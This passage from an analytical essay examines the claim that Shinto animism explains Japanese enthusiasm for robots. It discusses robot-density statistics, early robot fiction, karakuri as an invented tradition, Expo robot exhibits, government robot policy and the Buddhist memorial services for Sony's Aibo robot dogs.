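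MacDorman and colleagues think that Shinto and Buddhism have had a lasting influence on Japanese attitudes to technology, and they list religion as a likely cause, along with economic structure and government policy. But after comparing the attitudes of university staff in Japan and the United States, they conclude that factors other than attitude better explain the adoption of robots. They also recall that Japanese researchers they had interviewed commonly gave Shinto animism as a reason for the country's acceptance of robots, though none admitted to believing in it personally.

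### Does Japan still lead?

Japanese and American robot counts from the early 1980s are hard to compare because the Japanese industry association included simple manipulators that the American one left out. Japan was well ahead by either definition, and it remained ahead. MacDorman and colleagues, citing The Economist, report that by 2000 Japan had ten times as many industrial robots per head as the United States.

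The usual measure today is robot density, the number of industrial robots operating per 10,000 manufacturing employees. The 2024 figures below come from the International Federation of Robotics' *Robot density surges in Europe, Asia and Americas*. The 2025 figures, which the federation published in November 2026, appear in Interempresas' *La densidad de robots es mayor en Corea del Sur* and Evertiq's *Bara fyra länder har mer robotiserad industri än Sverige* (2026).

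| Country | 2024 | 2025 | Rank in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1,220 | 1,066 | 1 |
| Singapore | 818 | 873 | 2 |
| Germany | 449 | 469 | 3 |
| Japan | 446 | 452 | 4 |
| Sweden | 377 | 392 | 5 |
| Denmark | 329 | 352 | 6 |
| United States | 307 | 323 | 8 |
| China | 166 | 193 | 19 |
| World average | 132 | 152 | |

Small differences in this table mean little, because the results depend on how well each country counts its workers. In the International Federation of Robotics' *Global Robot Density in Factories Doubled in Seven Years* (2024), China ranked third in the world, ahead of Germany and Japan. The federation then adopted new Chinese employment data, and China dropped to twenty-second. South Korea's fall in 2025 is probably also a statistical effect, since South Korea installed 30,600 robots the year before and is unlikely to have scrapped an eighth of its stock.

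Japan now has about 1.4 times as many robots per factory worker as the United States, although the tenfold gap was measured per inhabitant. Japan had 450,500 robots at work in 2024, according to a federation release on Presseportal, while China had more than two million. According to Xinhua's report on the federation's 2026 yearbook, Japanese factories installed 36,200 robots in 2025, 19 percent fewer than the year before, and the United States overtook Japan as the second-largest market.

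Some countries without a Shinto tradition now match or exceed Japan's robot density. South Korea's is more than twice as high, Germany's is level or slightly higher, and Sweden's is not far behind. These figures don't measure affection for robots, because managers buy industrial robots, mostly for certain industries. The federation attributes South Korea's position to its electronics and car makers, and Singapore's partly to its small manufacturing workforce. High density therefore doesn't prove that Koreans love robots today or that the Japanese did in the 1980s.

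Okuno's version of the thesis, which credits Buddhism and covers East Asia as a whole, fits the top of the table better than a purely Shinto version does. It fits less well with Germany, Sweden and Denmark, which have Christian backgrounds, and with China, which has a long Buddhist history but less than half of Sweden's robot density.

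## How robots were presented as a Japanese tradition, from Astro Boy to Paro

By the late 1980s the names were disappearing from Japanese factory robots. About a decade later, companies began to build social robots, meant to live among people as companions and helpers. Writers again explained the country's interest in robots by its traditions, usually pointing to Astro Boy, Tezuka's robot hero of 1951, and to karakuri, the mechanical dolls of the Edo period. Both are part of Japanese history, but the idea that they belong to one long national tradition of friendly robots is much newer, and historians can say roughly who put it together and when.

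### Robots before Astro Boy

The historian of science Kenji Ito (2010), in *Vor Astro Boy* ("Before Astro Boy"), found that many robots in early Japanese fiction were unwelcome. If belief in spirits makes the Japanese welcome robots, we would expect these early ones to be fairly welcome too. His most striking example is *Mister F*, a 1939 novel by Juza Unno, the founding father of Japanese science fiction. A Russian scientist builds a robot that looks like a Japanese boy and brings it to Japan, where it takes over the boy's identity and carries out secret operations. The robot has no personality. It obeys the enemy, or runs wild when it breaks down, and its maker repeatedly boasts of Russian science and belittles the Japanese.

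Other robots of the period were less frightening. Unno's Princess Olga, from a novel of 1940–41, has an electric brain with vacuum tubes and ably assists a Japanese scientist, though she cannot make friends. Tank Tankuro, the hero of a comic that ran in a boys' magazine from 1934 to 1936, is a black ball with a samurai topknot who pulls swords and cannons out of the holes in his body and often blunders. Kenji Ito concludes that Japanese robots before the war differed little from European ones, such as those in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* and Fritz Lang's film *Metropolis*. This similarity is stronger evidence against the animism thesis than a single Russian villain is.

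There was also at least one deliberately friendly machine. In 1928 the biologist Makoto Nishimura built Gakutensoku, a giant seated figure that moved by compressed air, changed its expression and held a pen. Čapek's play, about artificial workers who rise against their makers, had reached Tokyo four years earlier, and Nishimura wanted an artificial human that was nobody's slave. "Gakutensoku" means roughly "learning from the laws of heaven", which sounds religious, but Nishimura also drew on theories of evolution, particularly the idea that living things advance by mutual aid. He thought he had to argue for a kindly artificial human, so he can't have assumed that his audience already believed in one.

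Japanese people also visited shrines and temples in the 1930s, when the state was energetically promoting Shinto, so religion alone can't explain why Mister F gave way to Astro Boy within twelve years. An advocate of the thesis could answer that readers feared Mister F because he was Russian, and would have liked a Japanese robot. That is quite possible, but then their reactions would have depended on whose side the robot was on and had little to do with believing it had a spirit.

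### The boy with the atomic motor

Kenji Ito studied comics from the years after Japan's surrender, using a collection that the American occupation's censors had gathered. Villains still owned robots, but robots appeared more often as the hero's friends and helpers, and the comics' authors were full of hope about science. In a comic from 1948, three years after Hiroshima, a fifteen-year-old and his friend build a submarine, an electric robot and an atomic bomb, then use the bomb on the hideout of an evil undersea king. Ito traces the enthusiasm to the defeat, and especially to the bomb. Science now seemed able to do anything, so a robot that thought for itself no longer seemed absurd.

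Tezuka did not entirely share this mood. In his *Metropolis* (1949), a scientist creates Michi, a robot made of synthetic protein. Michi befriends humans without knowing that it is a robot, but comes to feel that they have betrayed it. It leads a robot revolt against them and dies as its body decays.

Astro Boy followed two years later. His Japanese name, Tetsuwan Atomu, means "mighty atom", and he has a 100,000-horsepower atomic motor. He looks like a lovable boy, judges right and wrong for himself and protects people. Kenji Ito, in *Before Astroboy*, describes him as expressing extreme optimism about science, closely tied to atomic energy, and a vision of Japan as a technological utopia.

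Tezuka's often-quoted remark about "quiet acceptance" doesn't describe the society he drew in the Astro Boy stories, which are often darker. A scientist named Tenma builds Astro Boy to replace a son who died in a road accident, then sells the robot to a circus because it does not grow. Humans own robots, and many resent them or treat them cruelly. In one story from the 1960s, a robot called the Blue Knight leads a revolt.

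Astro Boy influenced the engineers. Mateja Kovacic, a historian of technology, quotes the Honda engineer behind the walking humanoid ASIMO, who recalled that his first instruction at the company was "Make Atom!" An industrial robot designer at Mitsubishi had dreamed of making Astro Boy since high school. Cosima Wagner's *Robotopia Nipponica* (2008), a German doctoral thesis on the acceptance of robots in Japan, found that such positive stories strongly influenced both developers and consumers. This partly supports the observation behind the animism thesis, because it suggests that many Japanese people did grow up with a friendly attitude to robots. But they could have picked up that attitude from television, without any influence from Shinto.

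### Dolls that carried tea

A karakuri is a doll that moves by a hidden mechanism, without a puppeteer. The most famous kind serves tea. Its spring is wound in advance, but it stays still until the host puts a full cup on its hands. Then it carries the tea to the guest and stops. When the guest has drunk the tea and put the cup back, the doll returns to where it started. An illustrated manual of 1796, the *Karakurizui*, described the parts in enough detail for a reader to build one.

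Atsuo Takanishi, the Waseda University engineer whose grandmother saw a soul in stones, emphasizes this exchange between doll and guest. His paper *Humanoid Robots, and the Culture and History of the Japanese People* (2011) contrasts it with European automata, which played or wrote something with great precision and then stopped. He traces a line from karakuri through comics to the humanoids in his own laboratory. But he also says that the more complicated karakuri, with weights and springs, appeared after clocks had arrived from the West, so even this native tradition had some foreign origins.

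Selma Šabanović, in *Inventing Japan's 'robotics culture'*, reports that karakuri dolls had fallen into relative obscurity before people took them up again in the 1960s to answer the charge that Japan merely copied foreign technology. She calls the link between the dolls and modern robots an invented tradition, the historian Eric Hobsbawm's term for a recent practice or idea that people present as ancient. The dolls are old, but their role as the ancestors of modern robots dates from the 1960s.

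Companies found the ancestry useful. In 2005 Toshiba, which goes back to a workshop founded by the karakuri maker Hisashige Tanaka, marked its 130th anniversary with a public event about the "DNA of passion" that began with his ten-thousand-year clock. Toshiba's link to Tanaka is real, but Kovacic argues that companies and the government built up such robot "lineages" into a national robot history. She connects them with *monozukuri*, the ideal of skilled manufacturing, and with nihonjinron, the popular and scholarly writing that explains Japan by a unique national character. In 2007 the National Museum of Nature and Science in Tokyo exhibited karakuri, cartoons and the latest robots together.

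Wagner similarly found that most of the usual arguments for a Japanese love of robots, including the appeals to karakuri and ancient Shinto, were invented traditions. She traced the positive stories about robots to the years after the war, when Japan's technological inferiority was painfully obvious and optimism about science became a way for the Japanese to assert themselves toward the West. Different groups have since used the stories for their own ends. Exporters, for example, have a reason to say that robots come naturally to Japan, and in 2008 the country's trade promotion agency handed out a leaflet on the "Japanese Way of Robotics" at the Hannover industrial fair.

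### A hundred robots at the Expo

The World Expo in Aichi, the centre of the Japanese car industry, presented robots as a Japanese tradition on the largest scale. It drew over 22 million visitors between March and September 2005. About a hundred different robots cleaned, gave directions, provided security and looked after children. The economy ministry wanted "partner robots" for the general public to become a major industry, and Kitano cites the ministry's estimate that the robot market could reach 6.2 trillion yen by 2025.

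The organisers placed several karakuri at the entrance to the robot pavilion as forerunners of the machines inside. The Japan Pavilion, a modern pod with a traditional bamboo structure woven into it, had only one robot, the furry therapy seal Paro. Šabanović, who visited the Expo, writes that it presented technology as being in harmony with Japanese tradition and did not mention the social and ecological upheaval that industry had brought to the country.

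Two industry and government bodies also drew up safety guidelines, so that no mishap would "hinder a healthy penetration of robots into human lives". The anthropologist Jennifer Robertson, in The American Interest's *Robots of the Rising Sun* (2010), adds that engineers watched tens of thousands of visitors in informal experiments to learn how people behave around robots. Any country might sensibly have taken these steps, but they show that the people in charge thought robots could easily fail to win public acceptance, and did not rely on animism to secure it.

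### Three robots and their traditions

Šabanović had come to Japan that spring to study how engineers design social robots. She spent four months as a visiting researcher at a national laboratory in Tsukuba, mostly with the team that developed Paro, and interviewed 25 researchers at 16 other laboratories. The roboticists generally brought up culture without being asked. But they knew she was comparing Japan with the United States, and they were speaking English to a foreigner, which she thinks encouraged them to explain what was Japanese about their work. When she checked their publications and what she had seen in the laboratory, she found the same concern with culture. She later worked on a joint study with Paro's designer, Takanori Shibata, so she is not a complete outsider.

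Šabanović calls what the engineers were doing "repeated assembly". A roboticist takes an idea he considers typically Japanese, such as respect for craftsmanship, and designs or explains a robot in terms of it. This makes the robot seem more familiar. It also changes the idea, which now has to cover a robot, and people use the changed idea the next time. The animism thesis treats culture as a fixed cause that predates the robots. If she is right, engineers are partly making the culture that is supposed to explain their success.

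Paro is her clearest case. Shibata told her that its design continued the craft traditions of his home town, Nanto, and in 2012 he took her to see paper makers and woodcarvers there. He compared buyers of the town's expensive carvings with people who appreciate Paro, which costs about $6,000 in the United States. Two workers assemble each robot by hand from more than 200 parts and trim its fur, so no two look quite alike. But machines make the microcontrollers, and many of the parts come from abroad. Shibata also worked on the project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Zurich, which the story of Paro's origins leaves out. Paro is therefore a local craft only in a much looser sense than Nanto's woodcarving is.

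HRP-2, a humanoid from the same national institute, was linked to tradition rather late. The team took two years to build the robot, then spent six years trying out commercial uses with industrial partners, without success. They also taught it a folk dance, the *aizu bandaisan*. The official purpose was to preserve dances that might one day have no human dancers left. One researcher gave Šabanović a more practical reason, saying that a team that could not make a robot for entertainment could not make one for dangerous places either. A group of country hotels offered to buy HRP-2 as a dancing attraction, but the dance was too fast for the robot and damaged it.

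The team had also considered making HRP-2 look like Astro Boy. They decided against it mainly because his slim, round body left too little room for the parts, but they also worried that people would object to putting a boy to work. Instead they hired Yutaka Izubuchi, an artist known for the working robots in the cartoon series *Patlabor*. Engineering, money and cartoons influenced these decisions, but beliefs about spirits did not.

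The third case, *kansei* (roughly, feeling or sensibility) robotics at Waseda University, does involve animism. While most engineers who work on obstacle avoidance ask how a robot can get around an obstacle, the Waseda group wanted the robot to have a reason for avoiding it, based on what its own experience had taught it to value. They called this part of the robot its *kokoro* function, after the Japanese word for heart, spirit or mind. When they tried to make a robot play the violin with feeling, they found that measuring a human player's movements was not enough and had to add listeners' comments on the performance, so the feeling in the robot's playing came partly from the audience.

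A Waseda professor told Šabanović that a European at a conference had said the group was wrong to treat mind as *kokoro*. The professor attributed the disagreement to culture. Japan has "a strong animism idea", he said, so people there can accept that mind may be in stones, trees or artificial things, and he thought Koreans and Chinese could too. But Šabanović points out that such accounts omit similar work elsewhere. Cynthia Breazeal's robot Kismet, built at MIT, also displayed emotions and used emotional drives to govern its behaviour. So an engineer doesn't need a Japanese upbringing to want a robot with feelings, though a Japanese engineer may describe the project differently.

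### Paro's family register

Paro has also become known as a robot with a family register. In Japan the family register, or *koseki*, is the legal record of births, marriages and deaths, and only citizens have one. In *Robo Sapiens Japanicus*, a review of Robertson's 2018 book of the same name, Shibe and Tebble list Paro, Astro Boy and the cartoon robot cat Doraemon as robots that have received registers and special residency permits. A reader could easily take this to mean that an official in Nanto had legally registered the robot seal as a citizen.

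Šabanović describes a much more modest document, a "birth certificate" that comes with every Paro, names Nanto as its birthplace and is "styled after" a family register. Japanese buyers had bought about 2,000 Paros when she wrote, and a paper that comes with every one of them is much closer to a certificate of origin than to an entry in a public record. Accounts disagree about when Paro first received such a document, and the city may have issued a ceremonial one separately. Neither Šabanović nor the reviewers mention any right or duty that came with the document. Astro Boy and Doraemon are fictional, so their papers can't have had legal force, and Paro's probably had none either.

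Paro's family register certificate is better evidence of local pride than of animism. Paro's factory in Nanto stands on the site of an old silk plant, and the town's silk museum displays the robot on locally woven cloth. Nanto had good reason to celebrate a new industry, because 30 percent of people in the region were over 65. A family register records who belongs to which family, so the certificate doesn't imply that Paro has a spirit.

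### Robots, mothers and foreigners

Robertson finds a political meaning in these papers because a robot seal can have something like a family register for fun, while Koreans whose families have lived in Japan for generations cannot have one unless they become citizens. Summarizing her argument, Shibe and Tebble write that the rules of membership give robots more civil rights than some people. A Korean resident might find the joke in poor taste, but if the papers had no legal force, the claim about civil rights is an exaggeration, since such a resident has many rights and Paro has none.

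In an interview with CaMP Anthropology, Robertson argued more broadly that robots are so complex and expensive that they depend on state and corporate money, and so tend to embody their funders' conservative values. Her main example is *Innovation 25*, a government plan that Prime Minister Shinzo Abe introduced in February 2007. It described Japan in 2025, including a day in the life of the Inobes, an imaginary family with a household robot.

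According to Robertson, the planners expected robots to look after small children and elderly in-laws and do much of the housework, so that women would have time for more babies. She objects that this leaves women responsible for the housework and does nothing about the shortage of childcare, long working hours or the cost of education. She also argues that conservative politicians preferred robots to immigrants because robots have no foreign customs or bitter memories of the war. A roboticist similarly told Šabanović that bringing in people of other nationalities "makes people nervous" in Japan. Robertson calls all this "advanced technology in the service of traditionalism". Kovacic, in *An Anthropology of the Japanese Robot*, another review of the book, also stresses her point that policies which look innovative may not be socially innovative.

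If Robertson is right, a person could welcome robots without being an animist or even liking robots much. She cites economy ministry data in which elderly people said they would prefer to be cared for by their own children, then by a robot, then by a foreigner. Someone could rank a robot above a foreigner without being fond of either. But Robertson also accepts part of the animism thesis, since she calls robots "living things within the Shinto universe" in her 2010 essay.

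Robertson's argument is stronger as a reading of what the government wrote than as an account of what the Japanese think. Shibe and Tebble fairly criticise her for generalising about "the Japanese" and for paying too little attention to people outside the government. Policy was also less consistent than the plan, since Abe's own government opened a new visa route for foreign workers, including care workers, in 2019. Promotional documents are good evidence of what officials hoped for, but Robertson seems to have taken some promotional claims too seriously herself. She repeated an industry forecast that each Japanese household would probably own at least one robot by 2016, which was far too optimistic.

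### From clay figures to 2075

The government has since moved its target from 2025 to 2050. The Moonshot programme, a national research scheme launched in 2020, has two goals that concern robots. Goal 1 is a society in which people are free from the limits of "body, brain, space, and time", partly by working and socialising through robots they control remotely. Goal 3 is AI robots that learn by themselves and act alongside people. Neither goal's wording refers to Japanese tradition or is otherwise specific to Japan.

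A pavilion at the 2025 World Expo in Osaka presented robots as part of a Japanese tradition. Hiroshi Ishiguro, an Osaka University roboticist famous for building an android copy of himself, led the design of the pavilion, which was called Future of Life. *Living with Robots, Life with Robots*, a Stanford master's thesis (Gray, 2026), describes its three zones. The first led visitors from *haniwa*, clay figures placed around burial mounds between about 300 and 538, to modern androids. The second showed everyday life with robots in 2075. The third, Mahoroba, imagined humanity a thousand years from now, after it has left its biological form behind. Its name is an old word for an ideal land and appears in a chronicle of 712.

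This ancestry goes back much further than the one presented at the 2005 Expo, but the connection to robots is much weaker. Karakuri have gears, while *haniwa* do not. Well over a thousand years separate the *haniwa* from the androids, and the pavilion, as Gray describes it, showed no line of craftsmen or worshippers connecting them. The claim resembles Umehara's appeal to the Jōmon period. Other countries also have ancient statues of people, including some that stood in tombs.

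Gray is much more sympathetic to the pavilion, and sees in it a way to think of robots as something other than a threat to people or a replacement for them. But Gray also observes that elderly people, care workers and factory workers are mostly missing from such official visions. Gray had operated robots remotely for 1X, a company that makes humanoid robots for the home, and concludes from this that robots are still far from being able to live with people at home on their own.

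### Do the engineers believe it?

Gray argues that for many engineers, talk about tradition expresses a commitment that guides their work, and objects that critics such as Robertson, Šabanović and Kovacic have mostly treated it as something to take apart. The objection is a good one. Such talk brings in money, but a person can benefit from a belief and still hold it honestly.

Takanishi's essay contains both motives. He recalls a 2004 international symposium on robot ethics in Sanremo, where the Japanese side argued that it was too early to discuss the harm robots might do, and that there would be no proper robot market until someone found good uses for them. He also mentions noticing a good-luck charm from the Munakata shrine on one of his laboratory's walking robots. He supposes that his students put it there, as casually as people pray for the safety of their cars. The charm was probably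 not meant to impress a ministry, but it was a wish for safety, like the drivers' New Year straw.

Takanishi also writes that one family of emperors has ruled Japan without interruption since 660 BC, a date from legend. He has told Šabanović that the Japanese process natural sounds in the left half of the brain, and he connects this with their treating everything as if it had a soul. He presumably believes these claims as sincerely as he believes that humanoid robots descend from karakuri, which is a reason to treat him fairly but doesn't make his history any more accurate.

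Engineers also disagree with one another. MacDorman and colleagues cited animism, but the engineers they interviewed did not profess it. In interviews in 2017, Ishiguro and Masahiro Mori, who finds Buddha-nature in robots, both dismissed the supposed connection with Shinto, and Ishiguro was uncomfortable with the phrase "Japanese culture". Eight years later, Ishiguro led the design of an Expo pavilion that began with *haniwa*. He may have changed his mind, or he may have needed to present a national story for the Expo.

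Sincere engineers could also end up serving state policy. A ministry with a robot plan can fund engineers whose convictions already suit the plan and invite them to speak at its exhibitions, which leaves sceptics less prominent. The public would then hear a great deal about animism even if most roboticists gave it little thought. Nobody has counted how many Japanese roboticists hold such beliefs, so it is hard to say how far this has happened.

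Engineers' convictions may well help to explain what Japanese laboratories chose to build. Someone who grew up wanting to make Astro Boy is likely to build a humanoid given the chance, and researchers who believe in *kokoro* will try to program it. But engineers who say that the Japanese public sees a soul in robots are describing public opinion without having asked the public.

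## Temple memorial services for the robot dog Aibo

Since 2015 a Buddhist temple east of Tokyo has held funerals for Aibo, Sony's robot dog. The services began because a repair firm needed spare parts and its staff were reluctant to take them from dogs that people had loved. This practical origin complicates the funerals' use as evidence of animism. News agencies reported them around the world, and they seem to show ordinary customers, not just engineers, treating a robot as if it had a soul.

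### From sell-out to spare parts

Sony launched Aibo in 1999 at 250,000 yen. Narumi Satō's *Remembering AIBO*, an article on Nippon.com, says that the 3,000 dogs for the Japanese market sold out in twenty minutes. An Aibo could walk, sit, kick a ball and wag its tail, but it did no useful work. Sony sold about 150,000 before ending production in 2006, and repaired them until 2014, when it ran out of parts.

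By then Nobuyuki Norimatsu, a former Sony employee, had founded A-Fun, a company that repairs products their makers no longer support. Nobody at A-Fun had worked on Aibo before, and the first repair took four months. When news of it spread, orders came in from all over Japan. The only source of parts was other Aibos, so A-Fun bought old ones at internet auctions until owners began to donate theirs. The staff called these "donor bodies". Norimatsu told Satō that the company wanted to show the robots respect and pray for their souls before dismantling them.

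Accounts differ on who approached the temple. Satō credits Ikuhiro Kanbara, an A-Fun engineer who lived near Kōfuku-ji, a 450-year-old temple in Isumi, Chiba Prefecture. In *Toward an Affective Sense of Life* (2021), an anthropological study of the services, White and Katsuno report that Norimatsu heard an "interesting Buddhist monk" on local radio and sought his help. Both accounts could be true, and in both the idea came from the repair firm rather than from the owners or the priest.

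The priest, Bungen Ōi, held the first service in January 2015, for 17 dogs according to Satō and 19 according to Jennifer Robertson in *Robot Reincarnation*. The sixth, in April 2018, was for 109 robots. NHPR, an American public radio station, reported that A-Fun had by then held funerals for about 800 Aibos. That seems high for six services that started with fewer than twenty dogs, but even if it is right, it is only about one in every 190 Aibos that Sony sold. Emiko Norimatsu, who runs the company with Nobuyuki, said in an interview for Kamino, Šabanović and Jung's *The Lifecycle of Social Robots* (2024) that many owners had thrown out their broken dogs before A-Fun offered repairs. In 2023 the company was arranging funerals for 60 to 70 dogs a year, though more owners wanted them.

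After each service the staff pack the dogs into boxes and take them to the repair centre. Restoring one Aibo takes five or six donors. A-Fun may then place the restored dog with a new owner, whom it calls a "foster parent".

### What the priest said

White attended the April 2018 service. The dogs lay on a three-tiered altar covered in white linen, facing about fifty people, among whom A-Fun's staff outnumbered the owners. Ōi chanted from the Lotus Sutra, the main scripture of his school, and moved along the row waving prayer beads to release the spirits from their mechanical bodies. He then chanted a prayer he had written himself instead of the usual set verses. A small humanoid robot called Palro recited the closing sutra, with two robot dogs assisting.

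Ōi's prayer begins with the industrial revolution and moves to Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Ōi mentions dynamite and radium as inventions that first helped people and later made them suffer. He then says that animate and inanimate things do not really differ, and only seem to because humans observe so poorly. He adds that this sensibility is particular to the Japanese and could save civilisation. At the end he asks that the feeling reach Aibo and "the spirit seemingly within the machine". White and Katsuno chose "seemingly" to translate a Japanese phrase that leaves open whether there is a spirit.

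Ōi's other remarks are just as hard to interpret. *Fido funeral in Japan a send off for robot dogs* (2018), an AFP story in The Jakarta Post, quotes him as saying that "all things have a bit of soul". He told Satō that Aibo was a machine without feelings that acted as a mirror for human emotions. These statements are compatible if Ōi means by "soul" the Buddha-nature that is in everything, including robots.

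Ōi holds a doctrine about inanimate things and is plainly fond of robots, which fits the animism thesis fairly well, except that his fondness for machines seems to have come first. The thesis needs the doctrine to have made him warm to the robot. He was a radio enthusiast in his youth, and he told White and Katsuno that his teachers had taught him that mountains, rivers, grasses and trees have Buddha-nature, but that he had never understood it. He said he finally came to understand it through Aibo, "not through thinking but through feeling".

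Some scholars make too much of the chanting robots. *Cybernetic Funeral Systems* (Arnold, Gould and colleagues, 2021) argues that when robots perform rites for other robots, "human participation is reduced to observation". Yet A-Fun's engineers had programmed an Aibo to recite sutras at the fourth service, and Ōi conducted nearly all of the sixth himself. *Robot death care*, a related paper by Gould, Arnold and colleagues, asks when a robot's involvement affirms care for the dead and when it breaches that care. This question suits the services better because it directs attention to what the living think they owe.

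### The dog that tore the screen

The anthropologist Akinori Kubo studied Aibo's engineers and owners, and his work is the best evidence of what people thought of the robot dogs while the dogs still worked. Kubo (2007) explains in *Technology as Mediation* that Sony's engineers began with the American researcher Rodney Brooks's approach to robot control. A robot built this way reacts to its surroundings through many simple behaviours instead of following one overall plan. It copes well with an untidy living room but cannot carry out complicated tasks.

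The engineers therefore had to make an attractive product out of a robot with no particular use. They did it by rewriting Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. Sony replaced his second law, which requires a robot to obey people, with one that requires it to love its owner. Sony's third law allows the robot to say nasty things back now and then. An Aibo that ignored an order could be working as Sony intended.

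Gygi retells two incidents from Kubo's fieldwork. At an owners' meeting in a community centre, an Aibo walked up to a paper screen, stopped, looked around and pushed its head through the paper. Its owner ran over and freed it while the others laughed and worried. The owner attributed this to the dog's reckless and mischievous personality, whereas an engineer would say that its sensors had failed to register the paper as an obstacle. In the other, an Aibo failed to respond when certain people told it to shake hands, because the pitch of their voices did not trigger its voice recognition. It looked as if the dog disliked them.

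The fault seemed like personality partly because nobody in the room could see its cause. The dog's pause before the screen also looked like thought. The owner's quick rescue mattered too, because a dog left stuck in a screen with its legs still moving is obviously a broken machine. Kubo concludes that the personality came from the dog's movements, the room and the owner's constant attention together. He rejects the idea that it came from a Japanese culture "which sees everything as animate". The owners found Aibo an "enigmatic existence", but they did not say that it had life (*inochi*).

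This is a rather weak kind of animism. The owners saw a personality in the dog, which is a sort of mind, but they did not call it alive. Their attachment also surprised Sony, which had expected buyers to enjoy having advanced technology at home. The company had aimed at men in their thirties, but many of the most devoted owners were women over fifty who made clothes for their dogs. If Japanese engineers had assumed that Japanese people see a soul in machines, they would presumably have expected this attachment.

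Kubo did fieldwork with Japanese owners, which can't show that an owner in Ohio would have explained the torn screen in the same way. Research at the University of Washington suggests that many would have. In *Hardware companions?* (2003), Friedman, Kahn and Hagman analysed 6,438 posts from online Aibo forums, presumably written mostly outside Japan. Three-quarters of the participants wrote about Aibo as technology, but 49 percent also described it as lifelike in some way, 60 percent attributed mental states to it, and 59 percent described some social rapport with it. They seldom thought it deserved respect or had rights. The forum participants were enthusiasts, as were the owners at Kubo's meetings.

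### Spirit, thanks, grief and play

People involved in the temple services give different accounts of what happens to an Aibo's soul. Norimatsu told AFP that he wanted to return the souls to the owners, so that the robot became a machine whose parts he could use. Satō writes that such rites let an object's soul ascend to heaven. Emiko Norimatsu speaks of the Aibos living on in the bodies of other Aibos. These differences might count against belief in a spirit as the explanation for the services, but they don't prove that nobody believed, since mourners at a human funeral might disagree just as much. They do suggest that people were using "soul" for whatever made them hesitate to take the robots apart.

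Some participants do say they believe that objects have spirit. Ukai, a priest who had attended the services, told White and Katsuno that robots, cars and sewing needles all do. Matsunaga, a technology consultant who collects companion robots, agreed, but explained that "it's because I want to think so". Both would count as believers in a survey, though Matsunaga sounds more like someone who has decided to enjoy the idea.

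Gratitude suits the traditional rites for objects better than it suits the Aibo services. Most of the people Kretschmer met at the needle rite in Tokyo had come to thank needles for their work, but an Aibo does no work. Ōi did connect the Aibo service with tools by putting pliers, wire clippers and circuit testers on the altar beside the usual flowers and fruit. Donors also told A-Fun they were glad that their dogs could be useful, but the dogs became useful only when they were dismantled for parts.

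Evidence of owners' grief is easier to find. One owner wrote to A-Fun about crying when deciding to say goodbye, and another was relieved that there would be a prayer. Emiko Norimatsu said owners do not want repairers to remove scratches from a dog's body, because the scratches are proof of a life together. According to Kamino and colleagues, the main purpose of the funeral is to give owners closure.

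Some of the grief is for people. Emiko Norimatsu said that a growing number of customers donate their dead parents' Aibos because they feel guilty about putting the dogs out with the burnable rubbish. A son who inherited his mother's newer Sony dog told Kamino and colleagues that it mistook him for her and kept coming to look for her. He and his wife found this so hard to watch that they erased its memory, though they still play with it at the hour when his mother used to. His wife laughed that she switches the dog on and off whenever it suits her. The couple clearly care about the dog, but they could do all of this without believing it is alive.

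White and Katsuno emphasise amusement. Ōi joked constantly, sang a line of the Beatles to make a point about play, and cited the historian Johan Huizinga, who thought that culture grows out of play. The two anthropologists kept trying to find out whether people thought the robots were alive, and eventually decided that their informants enjoyed leaving the question open. This is convincing for Ōi and the consultant, but less so for an owner in tears. Much more of their article is about priests, engineers and enthusiasts than about people who had given up a dog.

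The temple and the repair company also benefited financially from the services, though it is hard to say how much this mattered. The temple receives donations, A-Fun receives parts, and Norimatsu believes that the ceremonies helped his company and encouraged Sony to release a new Aibo in 2018. He and Ōi firmly deny holding the services for profit. Robertson, who thinks animism matters here, also describes temples as partly a service industry that gains income, publicity and new clients from such rites.

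Robertson gives an earlier example in which the commercial side is clearer. In May 2002 Banshō-ji, a temple in Nagoya's electronics district whose head priest also ran a software company, held a memorial service for computers. Residents who wanted to get rid of a computer had to notify city hall and obtain a certificate. For 1,000 yen the temple prayed for the machine, dealt with the certificate and sent the parts for recycling. Some customers no doubt felt grateful to their computers, but the service was also a reasonably priced way to avoid the paperwork.

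One person can easily have all of these motives. Grief and guilt seem to best explain why owners send their dogs, and the service they send them to existed because of the need for parts. Talk of spirits gave everyone a respectful way to hand over the dogs and use their parts.

### Mourning robots outside Japan

People also form such attachments where neither Shinto nor Buddhism has much influence. Soldiers have mourned bomb-disposal robots, and many people name their robot vacuum cleaners. Discover's *Robot Funerals Reflect Our Humanity* suggests that Western societies are generally less warm toward robots than Japan but treats the battlefield as an exception. A soldier has an obvious reason to feel something for a machine that approaches the bomb in a person's place. That reason is closer to a seamstress's for thanking her needles than to an Aibo owner's for loving a pet.

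Companion robots allow a closer comparison with Aibo. When the American home robot Jibo announced its shutdown to users in 2019 and performed a last dance, news outlets reported its "lonely death". *Death of a Robot* (Carter, Reig and colleagues, 2020) mixed Twitter reactions to the end of Jibo, the home robot Kuri and the Mars rover Opportunity with reactions to the deaths of people and animals and the loss of other objects. The researchers removed identifying details and asked participants what each message was about. Participants labelled most of the reactions as about humans. This shows that people mourn robots in much the same words as they mourn each other, though a tweet takes little effort and the feeling behind it may be slight.

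Robertson draws the opposite contrast, between the temple services and a parts supplier's instructions for disposing of a Roomba vacuum cleaner, which cover batteries, wiring and recycling laws. But some of this contrast is between a pet and an appliance, since people who write about their robots online describe Aibo as a living thing considerably more often than they do the Roomba. Her chapter includes a better comparison, a robot baby dinosaur called Pleo, sold by Innvo Labs, a Chinese-owned company based in Hong Kong and Nevada. Under the company's "Reincarnation Program", an owner whose Pleo broke down could buy a replacement at a reduced price and have the old robot's learned personality loaded into the new body.

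Japan has a customary rite for objects and priests who are used to performing it, which the United States mostly lacks. An Aibo owner who wanted a funeral could post the dog to A-Fun, while a Jibo owner would have had to invent a ceremony. Japanese religion therefore helps to explain the form of the farewell much better than it explains owners' attachment to the robots. To learn more, researchers would have to offer the same ceremony to owners of the same robot in several countries and see who accepted.

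### Who buys robot pets now

Talk of souls has become more literal and more commercial with newer robot pets. Lovot, made by the Japanese company Groove X, is a warm, soft robot on wheels with animated eyes and its own voice. The company says that if it can no longer repair a Lovot's body, it will transfer the "soul", meaning the software, to a new one. After the Noto earthquake of January 2024, an owner asked the chief executive, Kaname Hayashi, whether owner and robot would meet again if the robot's body broke but its soul was in the cloud. Hayashi replied that the robot's memories were safe if it was connected to the internet, and that owners should not feel guilty about leaving it behind.

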